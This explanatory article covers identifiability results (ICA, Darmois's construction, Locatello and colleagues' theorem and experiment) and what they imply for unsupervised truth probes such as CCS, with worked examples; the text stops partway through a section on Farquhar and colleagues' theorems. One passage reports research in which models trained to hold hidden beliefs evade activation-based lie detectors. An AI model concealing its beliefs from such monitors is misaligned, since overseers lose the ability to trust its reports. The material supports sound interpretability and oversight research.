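# Impossibility results for unsupervised disentanglement and what they mean for truth probing

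## Truth probes, latent factors and what it means to be identifiable

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers build truth probes because a model's text is an imperfect guide to the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. Most truth probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. A few learn from unlabelled data, and these face the old statistical problem of identifiability, which is whether observations alone can determine the hidden quantities behind them. In representation learning, the branch of machine learning that looks for useful descriptions of raw data, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning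 of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled data do not in general determine the hidden factors behind them without further assumptions. Researchers disagree about how far that theorem and related results apply to truth probes.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. That list is the activation at that layer and token, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

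A linear probe is about the simplest classifier one can put on top of an activation. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If φ(x) is the activation for a text x, then

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

where θ is the list of weights and b the constant. Geometrically, θ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a point lies. When people speak of a model's "truth direction" they mean a θ for which true statements land at one end and false statements at the other. The language model itself stays fixed throughout, and only θ and b change during fitting.

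Given statements whose truth is known, fitting θ by logistic regression is routine. The hard part is getting the labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that this kind of probing works only for concepts already defined precisely enough to build good data. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) adds that people have no labels for what a model knows, as opposed to what they think it knows, and that the gap between the two would widen for a system that knows things humans do not.

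### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed a way to find θ without labels. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in activation space that follows this rule.

CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair of two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but the method uses no information about which is which. It repeats this for hundreds of questions and collects the language model's activation for each text.

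The two halves of a pair differ in truth and in whether they end in "Yes" or "No". The next step, normalisation, removes the second difference. Burns and colleagues compute the average activation μ⁺ over all the "Yes" texts and the average μ⁻ over all the "No" texts, and subtract each average from the activations in its own half. For example, a coordinate that equals 3 for every "Yes" text and −3 for every "No" text becomes 0 everywhere and carries no information. The subtraction preserves the difference in truth only because the right answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". If it were always "Yes", the true texts would be exactly those ending in "Yes", and the subtraction would erase both differences. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two answers.

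A linear probe then maps each normalised activation to a number between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for the number it gives the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the number it gives the "No" text. The fitting procedure adjusts θ and b to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

CCS loss = consistency loss + confidence loss

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own it has a useless solution, a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, and the confidence loss is there to rule that out. For a confident and consistent pair, say p⁺ = 0.95 and p⁻ = 0.05, the consistency loss is (0.95 − 0.95)² = 0, the confidence loss is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total is 0.0025. For a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 the consistency loss is again 0, but the confidence loss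 is 0.5² = 0.25, a hundred times the total for the confident pair. Some other cases:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

The confidence loss is not enough on its own either. As the pair at 0.05 and 0.05 shows, a probe that called everything false would nearly minimize it. To answer a question after fitting, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. For the pair 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.95, so CCS answers "Yes" to whether cats are mammals.

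The top two rows of the table have the same loss, but the second classifies "cats are mammals" as false. If a probe has a low loss, swapping its outputs throughout gives a probe with the same loss, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so even a worthless probe could not score below 50%. They also sketch a way to determine the sign without labels, using conjunctions of statements. The ambiguity is small, a single binary choice for the whole probe, but it is a first example of two solutions that the objective does not distinguish.

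Another oddity of the formula is that the confidence loss is low only when p⁺ or p⁻ is near 0. As a result, the constant probe with the lowest loss outputs 0.4, for a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version in which the minimum runs over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and most later analysis does the same.

The confidence term in CCS does more than rule out the all-0.5 solution, which was its stated purpose. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, refitted CCS with one term removed at a time. On a dataset of statements about cities, accuracy stayed at 98% without the consistency term but fell to 70% without the confidence term, and blocking the all-0.5 solution by other means did not restore the accuracy. They explain this by arguing that the confidence term pulls θ towards directions along which the activations vary a lot.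 In contrast pairs, such a direction is often the one that separates the halves, but this preference is not specific to truth. Consistency isn't specific to truth either, since Schouten and Bloem note that one would expect it of any binary property. Burns and colleagues had motivated CCS by supposing that few other features in a language model would share this structure.

### Three things a probe might track

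Suppose a probe fitted this way sorts its data cleanly. There are at least three things it could be tracking. One is whether the statement is true, which is a fact about the world. Another is what the model holds to be true, meaning the information stored in its weights that shapes its predictions across many contexts. The third is what the speaker in the text would say, whether that speaker is an encyclopaedia, a forum user or a fictional character. These often agree, but they can come apart in any combination:

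| Statement and setting | True? | Held true by the model? | Would the speaker say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats are mammals", in an encyclopaedia | yes | yes | yes |
| A popular misconception the model has absorbed, in a forum post | no | yes | yes |
| "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", in a role-play of Charles Darwin | no | no | yes |
| "DNA carries hereditary information", in the same role-play | yes | yes | no |

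A probe fitted only on cases like the cats would score perfectly whichever column it tracked. The aether example comes from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, who sorted statements by whether they are true today and whether a historical figure would have endorsed them. They fitted probes on labelled true and false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in character raised the scores of false period beliefs by only 0.05, although the model played its characters convincingly. That looks like a gap between what a speaker would say and what the model holds to be true, but Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may instead track something related to truth, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in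 text.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truthfulness probe on a model's first answer in a conversation, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. In the Qwen model it examined, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. The facts had not changed between turns, so the reading must depend partly on the state of the conversation. The user's reply may have shifted the model's internal estimate of the truth, and this experiment does not separate the two explanations.

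The middle column of the table is the hardest to measure, because nobody can look up the right answers for it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, call their classifiers "belief probes" and interpret the output as a degree of belief, but acknowledge that they cannot easily separate a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, addressed this by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checking those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs.

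### Latent factors and disentanglement

Representation learning typically describes hidden properties like these with a two-step process, which Locatello and colleagues set out. First, the values of a few latent factors z are drawn from a distribution P(z). For a photograph, these factors might be which objects are present and where they are. Then an observation x is drawn from a distribution P(x|z). If there is no noise, x = f(z), where f is called the mixing function. An observer has many examples of x but no access to z or f.

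In a common illustration, two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. One microphone might record 0.9 times the first voice plus 0.4 times the second, and the other 0.3 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The voices are the latent factors, and the four weights make up the mixing function. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone, assuming the voices are statistically independent. The mixing here is linear, but in images and text the factors presumably combine in much more complicated ways, and the mixing function can be nonlinear.

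The raw recordings are entangled, because a change in one voice alters both of them. In a disentangled representation, each voice would have its own coordinate, which responds only to that voice. Locatello and colleagues describe the key intuition as the idea that a change in one factor should change one coordinate, but they note that the field has not agreed on a single formal definition of disentanglement. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call the term vague and prefer to ask whether the original factors can be recovered.

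In truth probing, the activations take the place of x. The latent factors would include a statement's topic, its sentiment, the speaker's opinion, and perhaps its truth. The mixing function maps these factors, through the text and the network, to the activations. A truth probe is meant to recover only one of these factors, so truth may be recoverable even where the full set is not. This framing assumes that truth is a latent factor, and a linear probe also assumes that the factor lies along a direction in activation space.

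### Identifiability

Hyvärinen and colleagues define identifiability for a model with parameters θ, which here stands for the unknowns of any statistical model and not only for probe weights. Each value of θ gives a probability distribution over the data. The model is identifiable if this map is one-to-one, so that different parameters always give different distributions:

if P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every possible x, then θ₁ = θ₂

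Their example is a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability λ. The long-run share of heads is λ, so coins with different values of λ produce different data, and the model is identifiable. A second version replaces the coin with a computer program. For each toss, the program draws a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if z is at least 0 and "tails" otherwise. An observer sees only the printed results. The probability of heads is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so it depends only on the ratio of μ to σ. The program prints heads about 84% of the time whether μ and σ are both 1, both 2 or both 50. The observer can therefore recover the ratio μ/σ, but not μ or σ separately.

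More tosses give a better estimate of the ratio, but they don't help distinguish between settings with the same ratio. The standard error of the observed share of heads falls from nearly 4 percentage points after 100 tosses to about 0.04 points after a million, when the ratio is known almost exactly. But the settings (1, 1) and (50, 50) still fit the results equally well. Statisticians distinguish practical non-identifiability, which comes from too little data or poor data, from structural non-identifiability, which comes from the model itself. A 2022 discussion on Columbia University's statistics blog treats these as probably the most important pair of definitions in the area. A larger dataset can solve only the practical kind. A better fitting algorithm doesn't solve the structural kind either because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, identifiability is a property of the model, not of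 the estimation method.

The economics dictionary entry *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) calls two parameter settings observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution, and a function of the parameters identifiable if it takes the same value across all equivalent settings. For the simulated coin, the ratio μ/σ is identifiable. So is the sign of μ, which determines whether heads is more likely than tails, but the size of μ is not. Settings that fit equally well form an equivalence class, which for the coin contains all pairs (μ, σ) with the same ratio. Getting a smaller class generally requires more assumptions. For example, μ becomes recoverable if we fix σ = 1, but that choice is a convention that doesn't come from the data.

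Whether an equivalence class does harm depends on how its members differ. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that ICA recovers each component only up to its scale, and that people usually do not regard this as a problem. A recovered voice that is twice as loud, for example, is still the same voice. Doubling every weight and the constant in a truth probe likewise leaves each text on the same side of 0.5, and the sign ambiguity in CCS can be resolved with one binary choice. The class would be harmful if it also contained a direction for the opinion of a character in the text, because that direction and a truth direction would give different answers to the same questions.

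The coin analogy is not exact. The loss that CCS minimises is not the likelihood of a probabilistic model, so the formal definition of identifiability does not apply to it directly. The closest equivalent is to ask which probes reach the same loss on the same contrast pairs. For any objective that uses no labels, we can ask whether it determines the truth direction or only a class of equally good directions that includes it.

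## Why hidden factors cannot be recovered from unlabelled data alone

The room with two speakers and two microphones is enough to show the basic problem. Write z₁ and z₂ for the two voices at a given instant, and x₁ and x₂ for what the microphones record:

x₁ = 0.9z₁ + 0.4z₂

x₂ = 0.3z₁ + 0.8z₂

Suppose, unrealistically for speech, that z₁ and z₂ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (Statisticians also call it Gaussian.) Someone now proposes that the real voices were not z₁ and z₂ but

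w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

On a plot with one voice on each axis, this turns every point by 45 degrees around the origin. Rewriting the recordings in terms of w₁ and w₂ gives

x₁ = 0.35w₁ + 0.92w₂

x₂ = −0.35w₁ + 0.78w₂

Both explanations produce the same recordings, so the second could be ruled out only if w₁ and w₂ had a different distribution from z₁ and z₂. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π)·exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Rotation by any angle preserves that distance, so w₁ and w₂ are also independent and standard normal. Yet someone listening to w₁ would hear both people at once.

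Hyvärinen and colleagues also show this by counting equations and unknowns. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. For the two recordings, the informative numbers are two variances (0.97 and 0.73) and one covariance (0.59). These give three equations for four unknown weights, and both sets of weights above satisfy all three. With ten microphones and ten voices, there would be 55 equations for 100 unknowns. A longer recording adds no equations, so more data cannot remove the non-identifiability. The same problem has been known for decades in factor analysis, an older method that explains many measurements by a few hidden variables, where it is called factor rotation.

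### Why non-Gaussian factors escape in the linear case

The argument relied on the round shape of the Gaussian cloud. Suppose instead that each voice takes values spread evenly between −1 and 1. The points (z₁, z₂) then fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. The rotated coordinates w₁ and w₂ are dependent, because w₂ must be 0 at the far right corner but can take almost any value in the middle. The data are therefore enough to rule out w₁ and w₂ as the independent voices.

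A short calculation shows that this holds for nearly every distribution. Begin with a preparatory step called whitening, a linear transformation of the recordings that makes them uncorrelated with variance 1. For factors that themselves have variance 1, whitening undoes the mixing except for an unknown rotation (and perhaps a reflection). So the only question left is whether a rotated pair y₁, y₂ can be independent as well. Let α be the angle, and let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of the true factors, assumed smooth. The log-density of the rotated pair is

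log p₁(z₁) + log p₂(z₂), with z₁ = y₁ cos α + y₂ sin α and z₂ = −y₁ sin α + y₂ cos α

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, this must equal a function of y₁ alone plus a function of y₂ alone. Differentiating such a sum once with respect to y₁ and once with respect to y₂ gives zero. Doing the same to the expression above gives

sin α · cos α · [(log p₁)″(z₁) − (log p₂)″(z₂)] = 0

and this has to hold at every point. One possibility is that sin α or cos α is zero. Then the rotation is by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which only swaps the factors or flips their signs. Otherwise the bracket is zero everywhere. Since z₁ and z₂ vary separately, both second derivatives must then equal the same constant, which makes both log-densities quadratic, and the only densities with a quadratic logarithm are Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the case of n factors in much the same way, with matrices.

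The general theorem does not require smoothness. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) attributes it to Pierre Comon (1994) and states it for data x = Az + μ, where A is an invertible matrix, z is the vector of factors and μ is a constant vector. If the factors are independent and non-constant, and at most one is Gaussian, then any other description of the same data by an invertible matrix and independent, non-constant factors has the same factors, apart from their order, their scale (including sign) and a constant shift.

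The underlying theorem dates from the 1950s, when Darmois and Skitovich showed that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, credit it with much of the theoretical understanding of ICA. The theorem also explains why ICA can still recover the factors when only one is Gaussian, since a rotation goes undetected only if it mixes at least two Gaussian factors. Forré notes that when two factors are Gaussian, the data cannot determine the rotation within that pair.

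The same property suggests how to find the factors in practice. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can search for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. A common yardstick is excess kurtosis, a number computed from fourth powers that is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. For independent factors with variance 1, and weights whose squares add up to 1, Forré shows that

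kurtosis of (w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k) = w₁⁴ · kurtosis(z₁) + … + w_k⁴ · kurtosis(z_k)

where the w's are now the weights. A 45-degree mixture of two uniform factors has weights of 1/√2, whose fourth power is 1/4, so its kurtosis is −0.6, half that of either factor alone. The absolute value is largest when all the weight lies on one factor. If every factor is Gaussian the sum is 0 in every direction, and the search has nothing to go on. Kurtosis is only a convenience here, and the theorem also covers non-Gaussian factors whose kurtosis happens to be 0.

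Linear ICA is an exception to the claim that unlabelled data cannot reveal hidden factors. It relies on the factors being independent and the mixing being linear. The remaining ambiguity in the factors' scale and sign does little harm. The ambiguity in their order would matter more for truth, because the recovered factors are unlabelled, and even if truth were one of them, someone would still have to work out which.

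### Darmois's construction for nonlinear mixing

We have no good reason to expect position, lighting and shape to combine linearly into the pixels of a photograph, so the natural next step is to let the mixing function f be any smooth, invertible function while still assuming that the factors are independent. The ambiguity then returns in a worse form, and non-Gaussian factors no longer help, for a reason Darmois found in 1952.

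His construction takes two observed variables and produces an independent pair from them, however strongly they depend on each other. Take height and weight. Keep height as it is, and replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of exactly the same height. Tall people weigh more than short people, but at every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 1. Knowing someone's height therefore tells you nothing about their percentile. In symbols, the new variable is

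y₂ = g(x₁, x₂), where g(a, b) = P(x₂ < b | x₁ = a)

which is the conditional cumulative distribution function of x₂ given x₁. The pair (x₁, y₂) is independent, and it still determines x₁ and x₂, because one can look up which weight corresponds to a given percentile at a given height.

Independent variables that come out of this procedure need not be the ones that went into the data. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the microphones record their sum and difference, x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. If the sum is, say, 0.8, then z₁ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and the percentile of the difference works out at z₁/0.8. In general, as long as the sum is at most 1,

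y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂)

Suppose the true factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let y₁ be the percentile of their sum, and y₂ the percentile of z₁ among pairs with the same sum. When the sum is at most 1, y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and y₂ = z₁/(z₁ + z₂). Other formulas apply when the sum is above 1. Like the true factors, y₁ and y₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but each depends on both factors. For example, if z₂ stays at 0.6 and z₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, y₁ rises from 0.32 to 0.50 and y₂ from 0.25 to 0.40.

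The mixing in this example is linear and the factors are uniform, so linear ICA would recover z₁ and z₂ from the same recordings. The data are just as informative as before, but the possible explanations now include curved mixing functions, many of which produce the recordings from factors with the right distribution.

The construction extends to any number of variables. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe it as a recursion that replaces x₁ by its percentile, x₂ by its percentile given x₁, x₃ by its percentile given x₁ and x₂, and so on. The variables can be taken in any order, and a different order generally gives a different solution. They also point out that the recursion yields independent components even if the original factors were not independent. So finding independent components in a dataset is not evidence that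 the data came from independent factors.

Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude more generally that almost anything one can compute from the data could pass as one of the independent factors. Before applying the construction, one can replace x₁ with another function h(x₁, x₂), provided the change is reversible. The construction then produces a second factor independent of h. Assumptions about the factors' distributions don't help, because one can afterwards stretch or squeeze each coordinate separately to give it any distribution.

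### Infinitely many solutions

Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised Darmois's result. They showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the space of mixing functions is limited, and they constructed parameterised families of them. An appendix to *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes two ways to get multiple solutions. One is to apply a linear transformation to the data before carrying out Darmois's recursion. The other is to pass a finished solution through a measure-preserving map, which moves individual points but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) also names Darmois's construction and measure-preserving transformations as the two general ways to build spurious solutions.

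The rotation of a Gaussian cloud is one such map, but other distributions have them too. If two factors are uniform on a square, we can rotate each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre and shrinks smoothly to zero before the edge of the square. This preserves area, so the points still fill the square evenly and the new coordinates are again independent and uniform. There are infinitely many ways to vary the angle with distance, and each gives another solution.

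In *Publications by topic*, Hyvärinen summarises the 1999 paper as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure. He also mentions a version of the problem that becomes identifiable under strong restrictions on the nonlinearity. Most later work either adds structure to the observations or restricts the nonlinearity.

### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

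Research on disentangled representations grew up in machine learning partly as a separate effort, with neural networks for models and images for data. Locatello and colleagues carried the impossibility argument over to it in 2019. Their Theorem 1 concerns d > 1 latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that are independent and have a density, so that p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). For any such distribution there exists an infinite family of one-to-one functions T, from the space of factors to itself, with two properties:

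1. T(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
2. Every coordinate of T(z) depends on every factor. Formally, the partial derivative ∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ is non-zero for all i and j, except possibly on a set of probability zero.

In their terms, z and T(z) are completely entangled. Darmois's recursion does not guarantee this, because its first coordinate depends only on x₁.

The proof transfers the Gaussian rotation to arbitrary distributions, in a few steps:

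1. Replace each factor by its percentile under its own distribution. The factors are now independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by its normal score, the value that has this percentile in a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The result is again independent and standard normal, for the reason given at the start of this section, but each coordinate now contains a share of every factor.
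4. Undo step 2 and then step 1. Each coordinate returns to its original distribution, and the mixing from step 3 remains.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 act on each coordinate separately, so they cannot mix or unmix anything, and all the entanglement comes from the matrix. To show that suitable matrices exist in every dimension, Locatello and colleagues choose a number a between 0 and 0.5 and form the vector v whose first entry is √a and whose other entries are all √((1 − a)/(d − 1)). The matrix I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, is orthogonal and has no zero entries. In two dimensions, a = 0.1 gives the matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each value of a gives a different matrix and therefore a different T, so the family is infinite.

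Two uniform factors give an example simple enough to work by hand. Step 1 changes nothing, because a uniform variable equals its own percentile. The matrix is the 45-degree rotation that produced w₁ and w₂ above.

| Factors (z₁, z₂) | Normal scores | After rotation | New factors T(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
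| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

From the third row to the fourth, only the first of the old factors changes, from 0.5 to 0.9. Both new factors change, from about (0.18, 0.82) to about (0.50, 0.97). Over the whole square, however, the new factors are as evenly spread and independent as the old ones.

The true mixing function f generates the data as x = f(z). A second mixing function, which applies the inverse of T and then f, maps T(z) to the same x. The factors have the same distribution in both models, so the observations cannot show which model produced them. A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to T(z), so no method that uses only x can be right in both cases.

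Suppose the first factor is how credible a statement is and the second is how cheerful its tone is, both as percentiles. In the rotated model, the first coordinate is above 0.5 exactly when credibility exceeds cheerfulness. A credible and very cheerful statement at (0.9, 0.95) has a first coordinate of 0.40, while a doubtful and gloomy one at (0.3, 0.1) has 0.70. Anyone who used that coordinate as a credibility score would rank the two statements in the wrong order and could not discover the error from unlabelled data.

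In 2019, Locatello and colleagues wrote that their result was "perhaps unsurprisingly" true and pointed to the 1999 paper. The part they claimed as new was the explicit construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe this construction as a slight variation on Darmois. Gresele and colleagues list the same map among the standard counterexamples, under the name "rotated-Gaussian", and observe that it turns any valid solution into another for every choice of rotation.

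### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 covers arbitrary generative models, with no restriction on the function that turns factors into data. The alternative model depends on this lack of restriction. In the uniform example the map T is curved, so if f is linear, the second mixing function is not. Someone with good reason to assume linear mixing could therefore rule out the second model, so the theorem does not contradict linear ICA. Any other restriction on f would have the same effect if it admitted the true function and excluded the alternatives.

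The theorem also formally requires the factors to be independent (a factorised prior), but Locatello and colleagues expected the result to extend to dependent factors. Gresele and colleagues use Darmois's construction to argue that when the observations are independent draws, no assumption about the overall distribution of the factors is enough to make the factors identifiable, whether or not they are independent.

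A third condition is that the learner sees only the distribution of x. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that Darmois's counterexample assumes each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. If the observations come in a meaningful order, or with an extra variable such as a time segment, the factors must satisfy more constraints and the counterexample may fail.

Theorem 1 requires the factors to have a density, which means they must be continuous. A statement's truth value is usually a yes or a no, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as stated. Similar ambiguities exist for yes/no factors, but they depend on the probabilities. Let t be a fair coin flip and b an independent yes/no factor with any probability. Define t′ as "exactly one of t and b is yes". Then t′ is also a fair coin flip and independent of b, so (t′, b) has the same distribution as (t, b), and either pair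 can describe the same data. If instead t is yes with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.7, the four combinations have probabilities 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. These are all different, so any rearrangement of the combinations changes the distribution. CCS relies on balanced datasets, which make the right answer a fair coin flip, as in the ambiguous example.

None of this proves that recovery fails for any particular real dataset. A method might still find the true factors because of how it is designed, and Locatello and colleagues say explicitly that real data may have structure that a well-chosen inductive bias can exploit. They say the method needs a bias that selects one solution among the many that fit, and the data must be such that this solution is the true one. For example, a method that always selects the smoothest mixing function that fits will be consistent, but it will be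 right only where the true mixing function is the smoothest one that fits. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this, since the competing solutions fit equally well, so whoever uses the method has to justify the assumption on other grounds.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods then in use had a helpful bias. The methods were all variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pulls the codes towards a simple reference distribution. This is usually a set of independent Gaussians, which, as Hyvärinen and colleagues remark, brings back the factor rotation problem in addition to the nonlinear one. The six methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE,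 FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE) added various penalties or constraints to this scheme. They shared the aim of making the coordinates of the code statistically independent across the dataset, in the hope that independent coordinates would be the true factors.

The seven datasets contained images of simple objects whose true factors are known. Four already existed, and Locatello and colleagues made the other three from one of them, a collection of plain shapes, by adding random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. They gave every method the same network architecture and a code of ten numbers. For each method they tried six strengths of the penalty, and they trained each strength with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Across six methods and seven datasets, this made 12,600 models.

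Six scores from the literature then measured how disentangled each code was. One of them, the mutual information gap, takes the two code coordinates that carry the most information about each true factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second. Computing any of the six requires the true factors or large numbers of labels, so they can be used to evaluate a method but not to run it without supervision.

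The penalties partly worked as intended. The encoder outputs a distribution for each image, and when Locatello and colleagues sampled from it, stronger penalties made the coordinates less correlated. But people normally use the means of those distributions as the representation, and the correlation between their coordinates generally rose with the penalty, except for one version of DIP-VAE.

Disentanglement scores depended heavily on the random seed. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the seed. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. No method was consistently best, and no rule for setting the penalty strength worked across datasets.

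Variation between seeds would be tolerable if good runs could be identified without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities available without labels, such as the error in rebuilding the images or the training objective, tracked the disentanglement scores. They found some correlations but no clear pattern. They also tried choosing a method and penalty strength by their score in one setting, where labels exist, and using the same choice in another. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen configuration did at least as well as a randomly selected model, so a choice no better than chance would get about 50%.

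| Where the choice was tested, always on a new seed | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Same score, same dataset | 80.7% |
| Different score, same dataset | 62.6% |
| Same score, different dataset | 59.3% |
| Different score, different dataset | 54.9% |

Only the first row shows a large advantage, and it assumes labels for the dataset one wants to analyse. For a new, unlabelled dataset, one of the last two rows applies. Even with a good method and regularisation strength, one still has to pick the seed at random.

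*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, extended it to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions about seeds and model selection. It also found systematic differences between the scores, depending on the definition of disentanglement each is based on and the method used to estimate the relation between factors and code.

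The experiment is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it. The theorem concerns models that fit the data equally well, while real training runs also differ in how well they fit, and some of the bad seeds may simply have trained poorly. The range of penalty strengths was fixed in advance, so a method may have done badly because the range didn't suit it. The VAEs, trained in 2019 on small images of shapes and toys, are also very different from the activations of a large language model. The more durable lesson is that, in these runs, low loss on an unlabelled objective was a poor guide to which model had found the true factors, and a researcher without labels had no dependable substitute. Locatello (2021) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, that labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset, even imprecise ones, were enough to train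 disentangled models and to identify the good ones.

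## The view that unsupervised methods cannot single out truth

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good models in their experiment without labels. Farquhar and colleagues argue that truth probing without labels has much the same problem, and they call their result "analogous" to the earlier one. They prove two theorems about the CCS loss, then alter prompts to show that CCS and simpler unsupervised methods often detect a feature of the text other than truth. They conclude that existing unsupervised methods are insufficient for discovering what a model knows, and expect future methods to have similar problems.

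Any such argument has to explain why CCS often works. Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS over ten question datasets and five language models. Choosing the answer that the language model itself rated more likely, with the threshold adjusted so that the two answers came out equally often, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This clearly affected only UnifiedQA, where the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Farquhar and colleagues accept that CCS can find accurate probes but dispute that its loss is the reason.

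### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

Theorem 1 starts from an arbitrary rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. The rule might be the right answer, whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin flip. Now define a probe that outputs p⁺ = h(q) for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) for the "No" text. Its losses are

consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

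confidence loss = [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0

The second line holds because h(q) is 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss than this one. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which equals h(q), so the probe reproduces the arbitrary rule exactly.

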